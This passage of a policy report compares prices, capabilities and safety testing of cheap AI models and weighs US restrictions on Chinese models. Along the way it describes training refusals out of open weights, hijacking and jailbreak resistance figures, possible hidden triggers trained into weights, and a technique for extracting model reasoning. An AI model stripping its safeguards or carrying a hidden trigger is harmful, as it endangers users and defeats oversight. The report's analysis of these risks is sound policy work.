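| V4 Pro, off-peak | DeepSeek | $0.66 | $1.98 | 6.3¢ |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, until January | Google | $0.75 | $3.75 | 9.4¢ |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | $1.40 | $4.40 | 13.6¢ |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | $1.50 | $7.50 | 18.8¢ |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | $2.00 | $6.00 | 19¢ |
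| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | $2.00 | $10.00 | 25¢ |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | $2.00 | $10.00 | 25¢ |

Luna and Haiku now cost less than DeepSeek charges for the model that leads OpenRouter, though other hosts may sell that model for less. DeepSeek's price has also gone up. V4 Flash, the version Lindy adopted, cost 14 cents for input and 28 cents for output in August, and V4.1 Flash costs more than twice as much for output even off-peak.

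The price order changes for long prompts. A request with 150,000 tokens of input and 5,000 of output costs 1.8 cents on Luna, 2.6 cents on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash off-peak and 8.8 cents on Haiku. An agent that carries a long history from step to step could cost more than three times as much on Haiku as on V4.1 Flash.

In the middle of the range, Sol and Sonnet cost 1.3 times as much per token as Qwen3.8-Max, 1.8 times as much as GLM-5.3 and about four times as much as V4 Pro. The gap in cost per task may be smaller or larger, because the models use different numbers of tokens. GLM-5.3 costs more than Sol on a task if it uses over 84% more tokens. Differences of that size are common. In the test described earlier, Fable 5.1 cost two and a half times as much per task as GPT-6 Astra at identical token prices.

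The cheap models also fail more often than the mid-tier ones. *Anthropic Haiku 5.5 costs 90% less than 4.5* (Rijo, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of professional tasks done by typing commands. Haiku 5.5 completed 39.2% of them and Luna 16.4%, compared with 70.6% for Sonnet 5.5. Haiku 4.5 completed none, so until October customers with this kind of work had no cheap Claude model to switch to.

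A customer can combine the two tiers by trying Haiku first and sending only the failures to Sonnet. Suppose a job costs 1 cent on Haiku and 20 cents on Sonnet, and software can detect failures. Running 100 jobs on Sonnet costs $20. Running them all on Haiku and then the 61 failures on Sonnet costs $13.20, or 34% less. Using a Chinese model for the first attempt would save the customer about as much and cost Anthropic only $1 of revenue, but 100 of the 161 attempts would then run on the Chinese model. Cheap tiers therefore affect where the work runs much more than they affect the lab's income.

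### Discounts for repeated and delayed work

Customers who can plan their work pay much less than list price. GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens, but only 10 cents per million for repeated input. If 95% of an agent's input is repeated, its average input price is 19.5 cents per million tokens, close to what DeepSeek charges for new input to V4.1 Flash. Output still costs $10 per million tokens, so the discount helps agents that use far more input than output.

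Sol's prices also fall for customers who can wait. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Sol* page lists 30% off for work that can wait two hours, 40% off for eight hours, and half price for large batches. At half price, the coding session costs 12.5 cents, slightly less than GLM-5.3 at its normal rate. Anthropic also halves Haiku's price for batches, while DeepSeek instead charges double at peak hours. The discounts suit work like overnight document processing, but a live chatbot can't use them because it has to reply right away.

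### Whether safety practice carries down the range

OpenAI and Anthropic publish safety results for their cheap models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers all three models in the family, including Luna, and treats each as having "High" capability in hacking and in biology and chemistry, the level at which OpenAI requires extra safeguards. OpenAI adapts the safeguards to each model. On the day it released GPT-6 Sol and Luna, OpenAI added an appendix about them to Astra's card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published two weeks later, covers jailbreaks, hijacking, mental health and whether the models obey restrictions. Anthropic publishes separate cards for Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

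The results for Haiku 5.5 are the most useful because it competes directly with DeepSeek's cheap models. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the figures below, which come from Anthropic.

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious coding requests refused | 66.6% | 84.3% |
| Malicious requests refused when operating a computer | 58.9% | 82.6% |
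| Harmless requests wrongly refused | 3.05% | 0.82% |

Haiku 5.5 refused more of the malicious computer-use requests than Sonnet 5.5 or Opus 5.5 did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that, in the same kinds of test, Opus 5.5 had the lowest refusal rate of any model Anthropic evaluated. So trained refusals don't get steadily stronger with price. Anthropic ran these tests without the classifiers and monitoring it adds on its own service, and the expensive models depend more on those safeguards.

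Haiku's hacking safeguards are lighter than those on Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, but it is also less capable of hacking. With safeguards off, an early version of Haiku completed 3.3% of a set of multi-stage hacking challenges, compared with 46.1% for Sonnet and 67.6% for Opus. By the measure used earlier for GLM-5.2, Opus's safeguards would have to stop about 95% of attempts to make Opus no more useful to an attacker than Haiku without safeguards.

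For an email assistant, resisting hijacking matters more than refusing harmful requests. In coding and computer use, Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's best models at resisting attackers who adapt their methods. It did worse than Sonnet and Opus on a separate benchmark, but mostly when it had to operate a graphical screen, which an assistant that only reads and writes email doesn't do. So a company like Lindy would probably lose little protection by choosing Haiku over Opus. Haiku got worse on conversations about weapons when customers' software supplied no instructions of its own, and Anthropic advises those customers to add safeguards.

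The flagships still get more scrutiny than the cheap models. For example, the independent evaluator METR tested whether Fable 5.1's sister model could speed up AI research, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models. Haiku poses little of that risk.

There is less evidence about Google's small models. Its price list includes "Cyber Permissive" versions of its three more expensive Gemini 4 models, which suggests that the ordinary versions restrict some hacking work. Hydrogen, the cheapest, has no such version. It may be too weak at hacking to need restrictions, or it may have fewer restrictions than the others.

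Lower prices haven't visibly come with weaker safeguards at the top of the range either. OpenAI cut Astra's price and tightened its hacking safeguards in the same release, and warned that some security testers would find their work harder, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026).

### Open-weight releases

A customer that wants its own copy of a model needs open weights, however cheap the closed models are. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, and Google publishes a family of small open-weight models called Gemma.

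Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to build the most dangerous version that a well-equipped attacker could make. Its researchers trained the larger model to stop refusing, then trained it further on biology tasks with a web browser and on hacking puzzles. OpenAI reported that even this version stayed below its "High" capability level. In biology, it was only slightly ahead of existing open models.

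That test is much better evidence than a refusal rate, because it assumes that someone will remove the refusals. It informed the decision to publish, but it could not prevent misuse of the copies afterwards. Suppose Anthropic published Haiku 5.5's weights. On Anthropic's own service, the model refuses 84.3% of malicious coding requests, and monitoring can catch some of the rest. If monitoring caught nine in ten of those (an invented figure), 1.6% of all the requests would succeed. On a downloaded copy without monitoring, 15.7% would succeed, and nearly all would once someone had trained the refusals away. More testing before release would not lower either of the last two rates.

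OpenAI's standard also limits which models it can release with open weights. It released gpt-oss after finding that the worst-case version stayed below "High", but a year later it treated Luna, its cheapest closed model, as "High" in both hacking and biology. Under the same standard, it would keep Luna's weights private.

Other American companies have different reasons to release open-weight models. Axios reports that Nvidia is expanding its Nemotron family because it expects customisable models to sell more of its chips and software. Thinking Machines designed its first model for customers to adapt. The AI Safety Index grades neither company. Nemotron was the only American open-weight model in OpenRouter's top ten in early December, so the most used American open-weight models aren't necessarily from the labs with the best safety records.

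### Whether customers stay or come back

Cheap models seem to be better at keeping customers than at winning them back, though the data here cover only one month on one platform. On Vercel's gateway in July, 85% of OpenAI's added volume went to GPT-5 Nano. The other 15% went to the rest of OpenAI's models, so their combined volume also grew.

Luna and Haiku reached DeepSeek's price level on 22 September and 7 October, but OpenRouter's totals show no return to American models since then. Use of the American models in the weekly top nine was 12% lower in mid-November than in early September, while use of the Chinese ones had grown by 82%. That count may leave out Haiku, which was still only tenth in early December. Six weeks is also a short time for companies to test a new model.

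Lindy's experience suggests why returning is slow. It evaluated open models for six to nine months before moving, and its chief executive, Flo Crivello, told followers that the move took 100 times more work than expected, according to Digital Today. The move cut Lindy's costs by 90%, which leaves little to save by returning. At the prices in the table above, going from V4.1 Flash to Haiku would cut the remaining bill by about 24% if all the work ran off-peak and by about 62% if it all ran at peak hours. That is roughly 2% to 6% of the original bill, which may not justify rewriting and retesting everything again.

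An older episode also suggests that matching DeepSeek's price isn't enough to keep market share. In 2024, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V2 at 14 cents per million input tokens, and OpenAI launched GPT-4o-mini at 15 cents. Du reports that OpenAI's market share fell from 65% to 34% over three years, while DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13% in 18 months. But even if all of DeepSeek's gain came from OpenAI, more than half of OpenAI's loss went to other competitors.

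Some customers move only part of their work to another developer. Digital Today reports that Harvey combined Claude Opus with Z.ai's GLM 5.1 and cut the cost of running its models to a third without losing quality. Anthropic kept the harder work. Haiku is meant to compete for the easier work, and Anthropic promotes it as an assistant that can take on parts of a larger job for Opus and Sonnet.

### What a cheap tier costs the lab

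A cheap model also attracts customers who would have stayed on an expensive one. Suppose Anthropic sells 100 units of work on Sonnet at $1 each, and 30 of them would move to DeepSeek if Anthropic had nothing cheaper. By offering Haiku at 5 cents a unit, Anthropic keeps those 30, but another 10 units that would have stayed on Sonnet also move to Haiku.

| | Without Haiku | With Haiku |
|---|---|---|
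| Work on Sonnet | 70 | 60 |
| Work on Haiku | 0 | 40 |
| Work at DeepSeek | 30 | 0 |
| Anthropic's revenue | $70 | $62 |

By offering Haiku, Anthropic keeps all the work but earns $8 less in revenue. Its revenue is lower than it would be without Haiku once two of the 70 loyal units switch down from Opus. A cheap tier can therefore reduce usage-layer harm while adding to funding-layer harm. Profit may fall less than revenue, because Haiku costs less to run, and customers who stay for Haiku may buy more Opus later.

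According to Newsroom America, OpenAI says that Sol came within half a point of Astra on a coding benchmark at about a fifth of the cost, and that many of its own employees use Sol by default. If customers do the same, OpenAI will lose sales of Astra to its own cheaper model.

### Whether cheap tiers speed up the price war

Critics can object that these price cuts intensify the competition that threatens safety budgets. Some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices match exactly, which supports this objection. DeepSeek raised its prices over the same period, so the recent cuts look more like competition between American labs than a race to the bottom led by Chinese developers. Lisk's estimates are consistent with this, since customers responded to price mostly by switching between closed models.

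A price war would probably hurt Anthropic most. OpenAI secured much of its computing power at well below current market prices and thinks it can withstand a price war, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Digital Today cites, while Anthropic has been buying expensive capacity at short notice. Anthropic, which has the best safety grade, may therefore have the least room to cut prices.

Low prices also make safety testing harder to pay for, because a test costs the same however little revenue the model brings in. If testing a model cost $5 million (an invented figure), Sonnet would need to sell about 1.3 trillion tokens, in the proportions of the coding session, to bring in that much revenue, and Haiku would need to sell 26 trillion. Labs with a flagship model can spread the cost by reusing its tests and classifiers, as OpenAI does when it covers Sol and Luna in an appendix to Astra's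 card, but a developer that sells only cheap models can't.

If the leading labs don't sell cheap models, they leave that part of the market to others. OpenAI's explanation that efficiency gains paid for its price cuts is also plausible, because the cost of a given level of ability has fallen quickly across the industry. If costs fall as fast as prices, the labs keep the same percentage margin on each token but must sell many more tokens to earn as much.

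### The dilemma for American open weights

Anyone can strip the safeguards from gpt-oss or Gemma as easily as from a Chinese model. Supporters of these releases reply that ordinary businesses have no reason to remove them and are better off with a model whose developer tested the worst case. They add that criminals gain little from a release that is no more dangerous than the models they can already download.

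This last argument is sound for gpt-oss, but it also implies that open-weight models are a weak way to win customers back. If an American model is well behind GLM-5.3, releasing its weights adds little danger, but few customers will switch to it. If it matches GLM-5.3 at everything, including hacking, releasing its weights gives attackers another model that is just as capable. Gpt-oss fits the first case, since it gets millions of downloads a month but isn't in OpenRouter's top ten.

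The argument also permits stronger releases over time. Each stronger Chinese release raises the level of danger already available, so an American lab can publish a stronger model and still say it adds little danger. Two careful developers following this rule could raise the limit together without either ever publishing the most dangerous model.

A developer can escape the dilemma to the extent that it can make a model that is generally capable but bad at dangerous work. Kimi K3 came close to this in July, perhaps by accident, when it rivalled the leading models on general benchmarks but fell far behind them at hacking. The deliberate way to do it is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. That seems more promising for weapons biology than for hacking, because the skills needed to exploit software overlap heavily with the programming skills customers pay for.

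## Government and company bans on Chinese models

Since January 2025, governments in Europe, Asia, Australia and the United States have restricted Chinese models, and many companies have told their staff not to use them. Nearly all of these measures apply to DeepSeek's own app and website or to government work, so an American business can still download a Chinese model's weights or pay an American host to run it, as Lindy does.

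### What each measure blocks

| What the measure blocks | Examples | Effect on Lindy, which uses an American host |
|---|---|---|
| The app on official devices | Texas, January 2025; Australia, February 2025 | none |
| The developer's online service | Italy, January 2025 | none |
| Government purchase and use | US Defense Department, December 2025; US civilian agencies, October 2026 | none, unless it sells to the government |
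| Hosting of the weights | an idea that the White House dropped in 2025 | Lindy would need its own servers or another model |
| The weights themselves | a US Senate bill of January 2025, which never passed | a copy already in the country would keep working |

The first measures came within two weeks of DeepSeek's release of R1 on 20 January 2025. Texas barred the DeepSeek app from state-issued devices on 31 January, and Taiwan told its government agencies the same day not to use DeepSeek. On 4 February, Australia ordered federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. The Czech government banned DeepSeek throughout public administration in July. None of these orders restricts private companies.

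On 30 January, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after the company said that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended downloads of its app on 15 February at the privacy regulator's urging and resumed them on 28 April. People who already had the app could keep using it. In June, Berlin's data protection commissioner asked Apple and Google to remove the app from their German stores because it unlawfully sent users' data to China.

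These privacy measures cut the connection between users and DeepSeek's servers. A company that runs V4 Flash on a server in Ohio has no such connection, so the complaint behind the measures doesn't apply.

Company bans mostly follow the same logic. Netskope, which sells software that controls employees' web access, said in January 2025 that about half of its customers blocked DeepSeek's website. Toyota and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries barred staff from using the service soon afterwards. In May, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate committee that Microsoft employees weren't allowed to use the DeepSeek app because of worries about data security and propaganda. Microsoft had been selling access to DeepSeek-R1 on its cloud since January. The two policies are compatible because prompts sent to the model on Microsoft's cloud stay with Microsoft. But a company that blocks the website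 may still unknowingly depend on a Chinese model, for example through a coding tool that runs on one.

### American rules in force

The strictest American rule is part of the annual defense law that Congress enacted in December 2025, according to Lawfare. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the text as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*. The law gave the Defense Department 30 days to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems, and it bars contractors from using DeepSeek in work for the department. The same rules apply to AI from High Flyer, the investment fund behind DeepSeek. For other Chinese developers, the secretary of defense only had to consider a ban. The secretary can grant waivers for research, testing, counterterrorism and critical missions.

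The contractor rule is narrow. An aircraft maker that can't use DeepSeek to draft a report for the Pentagon can still use it to draft one for an airline.

The Pentagon also keeps a list of companies that it links to the Chinese military. In June 2026 the list grew to 188 firms, and from 30 June it barred Alibaba and Baidu from defence contracts, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026). Alibaba denied any military ties and threatened to sue. A contract ban does little to limit the use of open-weight models such as Alibaba's Qwen, which people can download without a contract.

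In October 2026 the administration also barred federal civilian agencies from buying or using DeepSeek's products and services, according to ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026). *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that China's commerce ministry called the ban an abuse of national security and promised to respond to any real harm to Chinese interests.

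### Four ideas that the administration dropped in 2025

The Trump administration considered measures in 2025 that would have reached private companies. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* describes four:

- The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI developers to its Entity List, a trade blacklist.
- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber director considered a public warning about Chinese developers.
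- The White House considered an executive order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.
- The Commerce Department drafted rules against Chinese open models under its powers to protect supply chains.

Officials who worried about stifling innovation stopped all four ideas. The second seems to have been revived, since the House Homeland Security Committee cites a joint advisory that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency issued in September 2026.

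Of the proposed restrictions, blacklisting got furthest. An interagency committee approved DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies for the Entity List in 2025, but the Commerce Department held back the entries to avoid a clash with Beijing, according to *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action*, a Reuters story in Malay Mail from June 2026. By then the department had added no one to the list for eight months, the longest gap in more than a decade. As of mid-October, the government had still not listed any open-weight developer for copying American models, according to Zhou (2026), *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*.

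Z.ai's case suggests that American companies can keep using a developer's models after it is put on the Entity List, although a source told Axios that listing would "effectively cut off U.S. access" to them. Z.ai is already on the list under its older name, Zhipu, and Amazon and Google both host its models. The list stops American companies from sending goods, software and technology to a Chinese firm without a licence, but not from using what the firm has published. Listing DeepSeek would make it harder for the company to buy chips and might deter some customers, but a host could still sell V4 Flash.

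### From Kimi K3 to December 2026

Talk of a ban revived in July 2026, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models and White House officials accused the company of copying one of them. TechCentral.ie's *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026) reports that within days, 179 start-ups wrote to the administration to argue that blocking foreign models would "function as a tax on intelligence". The start-ups had an obvious interest in cheap models.

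The administration responded by defending open-weight development in general but calling large-scale covert distillation theft, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List entries would be "on the table" for firms that did it. Sanctions could have more effect than the Entity List on companies that host the models. If sanctions barred payments to Moonshot, an American cloud company couldn't pay the share of its Kimi K3 revenue that the model's licence may require. Hosting a model with a free licence involves no such payment.

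In August the White House adopted a framework for reviewing powerful models before release. Companies can voluntarily submit closed models, and the framework does not restrict open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. It left Chinese models to separate negotiations. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration appeared to fear a closed oligopoly more than Chinese competition.

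By November officials were discussing a milder measure. Reuters reported in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) that companies might have to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Qwen, was one example. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. Two days later two House committees published a report on their seven-month investigation. Its five groups of recommendations cover American alternatives, knowing which models companies run, sharing threat information, punishing illicit copying, and durable rules with allies, and none is headed as a ban.

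The table gives the latest known status of the main American measures.

| Measure | What it would restrict or already restricts | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Defence law for 2026, section 1532 | DeepSeek in Pentagon systems and contract work | in force since December 2025 |
| Civilian agency ban | DeepSeek in federal civilian agencies | announced in October 2026 |
| No Adversarial AI Act | federal use of AI from companies with ties to China's Communist Party or other adversaries | bill, introduced in June 2025 |
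| China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670) | federal use of Chinese AI and of software that relies on it | bill, introduced on 1 October 2026 |
| Defence bill for 2027, section 1651 | eleven Chinese developers and derivative models in Pentagon work | in the Senate committee's text in mid-October 2026 |
| Disclosure rule | companies' silence about their use of Chinese models | under discussion in November 2026 |

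The two stand-alone bills will lapse on 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless both chambers pass them first. The defence bill has better prospects because Congress passes one every year, but section 1651 could still change or disappear because the two chambers have to agree on a text. The House had passed its own version by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

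### How far the bills reach

Section 1651 of Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) would extend the DeepSeek ban to Baidu, Z.ai, Moonshot, 01.AI, MiniMax, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, ByteDance and Xiaomi. The secretary of defense would also have to issue guidance against any other Chinese developer the secretary judged to be a security risk, and contractors would have 90 days to comply.

The section covers derivative models too. It defines one as a model whose "weights, parameters, or training outputs" come wholly or in material part from another model, whether through fine-tuning, compression, distillation or merging. Three products show how far that could go:

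- Thomson-1 would fall under the ban because it descends from Alibaba's Qwen, however much Thomson Reuters has retrained it.
- Harvey's legal model, Tenet, would too, because Harvey built it on Kimi K3.
- Inkling, from Thinking Machines, is a hard case. The company trained its own weights but used Kimi K2.5 to write some of the early training data. Whether that is a "material part" is left to whoever enforces the rule.

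Section 1652 of the same bill would require contractors to give the Pentagon a list of the models in their product, including each model's origin and lineage, and to update it within 48 hours of a request. The list would also have to describe filters and other safeguards. This requirement bears more directly on safety than the ban does, and it also applies to American models.

The FIREWALL Act would affect more of the software industry. Agencies would have to remove Chinese AI from their systems and could not buy software that relies on it, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. Zhou points out that an American company that builds an application on Qwen could lose its federal customers. The heavy user in the earlier break-even example saves $324,000 a year with an open model. If it earns more than that from federal contracts, it would have to give up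 the model or maintain a second version of its product for the government.

### Raising Chinese developers' costs

Two other measures could narrow the price gap without banning any model. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on sales of advanced chips to data centres abroad, which Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes. A Chinese developer doesn't have to import a chip to use it, since it can rent time on chips in another country and log in from Beijing. The rule aims to stop this in three ways:

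1. It restricts sales to data centres in more than 20 countries under American arms embargoes, including China.
2. It requires data centres and chip exporters to check who ultimately owns or controls their customers.
3. It requires new licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk of diversion.

The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has said that Moonshot used clusters of advanced chips in Thailand. To address this kind of chip access, a June 2026 bill would help cloud companies flag and report suspicious customers, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026).

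The rule would probably have a modest effect on prices. Du estimated from a small sample that a 1% higher training cost goes with a 0.43% higher price. By that estimate, if the rule doubled a Chinese developer's training costs, the developer's prices would rise by about 35%, and a tenfold price gap would shrink to about 7.4-fold. The rule would also not change the price of models that are already public. American hosts run V4 Flash, for example, on chips in the United States, and their costs would stay the same.

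Defences against distillation would make it harder to learn from American models cheaply. According to Zhou, Anthropic announced several in October 2026. It stopped customers from editing the record of a conversation, a technique for extracting the model's reasoning, and prevented older Claude models from reading newer ones' reasoning. It also built a two-stage system to detect bulk copying, lowered suspects' usage limits, and charged for some malicious requests even when they returned nothing useful. Anthropic reported that these measures cut the reasoning copiers could extract by 90% to 99%. The company banned tens of thousands of accounts.

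Anthropic has acknowledged that these defences reduce its revenue and disrupt legitimate users. It puts the rate of false alarms below 0.1%, but if that rate applies to each request, a customer that sends a million requests a month could have up to 1,000 wrongly flagged. Anthropic asked other providers to adopt similar defences, because copiers who can't use Claude will turn to a less protected model.

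House Republicans have proposed sanctions on Chinese and Russian firms that improperly extract answers from AI models, according to Bloomberg's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026). Sanctions and technical defences do not remove what a developer has already learned from them.

Less distillation would have an uncertain effect on safety. It would slow developers with weaker safety practices and protect some of the leading labs' revenue. But if Kimi K3 was poor at hacking because Claude's filters kept hacking material out of its training data, a developer that can no longer distill Claude might train its next model on hacking directly.

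### Whether any ban has changed usage

There seems to be no study of how a ban on a Chinese model changed its use. The closest evidence comes from Italy, where a regulator made ChatGPT, an American service, unavailable for most of April 2023. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries. They found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while use of tools that get around blocks increased. A block on a popular online service can therefore lose much of its effect after a brief disruption.

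The bans on government use had no visible effect on the wider market. The civilian ban came between the weeks of 5 October and 16 November. The Chinese models in OpenRouter's weekly top nine processed 28% more tokens in the second of those weeks than in the first, compared with 22% growth for the whole platform. This is a weak test, because federal agencies probably account for almost none of OpenRouter's traffic.

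Public pressure hasn't had an obvious effect either. The House committees began questioning Airbnb about its use of Chinese models in April 2026, but its customer service still ran on Qwen in November. Zhou expects firms that sell to agencies or work in regulated industries to use Chinese models less. This is plausible, but nobody has counted how many have done so.

Some customers may have avoided Chinese models because they expected a ban. A company that needs nine months to test a model has a good reason not to choose one that could become illegal before testing ends. Usage figures don't capture this effect because they leave out customers who never started using the models.

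### Why nobody can recall the weights

The US government could order American hosts to stop selling Kimi K3 and order Hugging Face to delete its files, but that would not affect copies people have already downloaded. At half a byte per parameter, a common level of compression, the model's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running the model takes far more equipment, but storing and sharing it costs very little.

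A copy also needs no activation key or contact with Moonshot. Its owner can rename it, and even light further training changes the numbers in the file, so a search for identical files would miss it. The House Homeland Security Committee contrasts this with telecoms equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei, such as radios on towers, which workers could find and take down. Congress created a $5 billion programme to replace such equipment.

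A hosting ban would still work on companies that obey the law. Amazon and Lindy's host would both drop the models. But the ban wouldn't reach the people most likely to cause serious harm. The committee reports, based on public accounts, that in September and October 2026 an attacker used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model to break into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. South Korea had restricted DeepSeek more than a year earlier, but its measures applied to official devices and the consumer app.

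### Nationality as a stand-in for safety

A ban on hosting Chinese models would move work to other models, and its effect on safety would depend on which ones. For simple work, customers could switch to Luna or Haiku, which have better documented safeguards and cost about the same as V4.1 Flash, though switching would take some work. But the ban would not discourage them from choosing Grok, whose developer has a failing grade in the AI Safety Index.

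In the index, nationality is a reasonable proxy for weak safety practices. Five of the nine companies have a grade of D- or lower. A ban on Chinese developers would cover three of them, but not xAI or Mistral, and would cover none of the four companies with better grades. Outside the index the proxy is untested, because eight of the eleven developers that section 1651 would bar have no grade. Section 1651 also treats Tencent, which published independent tests of Hy4, the same as DeepSeek. Such a ban therefore gives Chinese developers no incentive to test their models more carefully.

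The usual reasons for restricting Chinese models have little to do with the safeguards this report has compared. European regulators acted over personal data. A State Department spokesperson said that Chinese models "are designed to advance Beijing's narratives" and censor dissent, according to Slashdot's *Lawmakers Probe Growing Use of Chinese AI Models In US Companies*, which quotes CNBC. Just Security notes that Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that DeepSeek-R1 distorted facts about the Baltic states. Influence is a real concern, but a politically neutral model can still help someone break into a bank. The House committees' report also warns about hacking ability and about safeguards that anyone can remove.

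### Who would gain from a ban

David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, calls OpenAI and Anthropic "a duopoly in terms of AI model revenue" and accuses the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competitors. A source close to the administration told Axios that every three to five months, the leading labs or their allies bring officials an idea for banning open-source models. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said he had not taken part in any conversation with the administration about banning Chinese open models, and Amodei has argued publicly that stopping American businesses from using them wouldn't prevent attacks.

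For every $100 that customers spent through Vercel's gateway in August, $14 went to open-weight models, nearly all of them Chinese. Those models processed 56 million tokens, which would cost $109 at the average price of a closed model. If a ban led customers to move all that work to closed models at average prices, their total bill would rise from $100 to $195, and the extra money would go mostly to a few American companies. In practice, many would choose a cheap closed model or drop some of the work, so the increase would be smaller.

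American open-weight models could limit that concentration, but the House committees found that the United States lacks a competitive one at the price and performance customers want. Newer releases may change this. In October 2026 the start-up Reflection AI published Beam, which has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them at a time, according to Zhou. Nvidia has invested about $800 million in the company. Congress also advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). As these alternatives improve, a ban would hurt customers less, and they would have less reason to use Chinese models anyway.

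### The case for a ban

Supporters' best argument for acting now is that a ban today would affect fewer systems than one in 2030. A House committee warned about Huawei in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying its equipment because it was cheap and worked. The House Homeland Security Committee sees the same pattern in AI and expects Chinese models to be harder to replace than Huawei equipment, because companies adapt the models and build them into other products under new names.

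A second concern is that companies could become dependent on Chinese models. Moonshot's licence already requires large hosts to negotiate, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. The committee also quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe a strategy of cheap exports and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Published weights offer some protection, since neither Moonshot nor Washington can take back a copy of Kimi K3. But a company that relies on regular improvements could find that the next version is expensive or unavailable.

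Supporters can also argue that tests aren't enough. The committee warns that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. There is a precedent for a ban that doesn't depend on test results. In June 2024 the Commerce Department prohibited the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software because Russian law obliges the company to cooperate with the intelligence services.

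That precedent fits DeepSeek's app better than its model weights. Antivirus software has deep access to a computer and takes regular updates from its maker, so the Russian government could have used an update to attack customers. A copy of V4 Flash on an American server receives nothing from DeepSeek. The remaining danger is that the developer trained a hidden trigger into the weights before publishing them. This would matter most in weapons, power grids and government networks, where a single failure could do great harm. The case for excluding Chinese models from those systems is strong even if no test has found a fault, but it is much weaker for an app that writes product descriptions.

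### Restrictions based on published tests

Just Security proposes testing the models, then setting standards, and only then imposing restrictions. It argues that a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allied governments. CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. In July 2026, the American and British testers published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 before its weights came out.

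Under the proposal, NIST would write standards for measurable properties, such as how easily a model can be jailbroken or hijacked, whether it contains hidden triggers, and whether it repeats a foreign adversary's positions. The standards would apply to open and closed models from any country. NIST can't make them binding, but its earlier guidance on protecting sensitive government information was voluntary at first and later became a condition of defence contracts. The government could then use the test results to decide which models, developers and uses to restrict.

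The two kinds of rule would treat some models quite differently.

| Model | Rule based on nationality | Rule based on tests |
|---|---|---|
| Grok, from xAI | allows it | allows it if it passes |
| Hy4, from Tencent | bars it | allows it if it passes |
| Thomson-1, which descends from Qwen | bars it | depends on how Thomson Reuters trained it |
| A copy of gpt-oss without its refusals | allows it | probably bars it |

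Unlike a rule based on nationality, a test-based rule would give developers a reason to improve. It would also make the disclosure plan more useful. Just Security argues that a label saying a service uses Chinese AI means nothing unless customers can look up how the model performs.

The proposal's advocate expects that no Chinese model would come close to passing. But GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests and withstood every known hijacking attack that CAISI tried, so the result would depend heavily on which tests counted and where the government set the threshold. A test of political alignment could in effect judge models by nationality again. Enforcement would also be uneven, because the supply-chain powers that Just Security wants the Commerce Department to use apply to foreign adversaries. Failing could keep Kimi K3 off American servers, while Grok would risk losing only government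 contracts and customers' trust.

The standards would also have to specify what testers examine. If they test the weights alone, every open-weight model does badly, including American ones, because anyone can remove its refusals. If they test the model together with a host's filters, a careful host could pass with a model that fails on its own. Testing the model with its filters suits a rule for hosts, because it measures what customers receive and rewards hosts that add protection.
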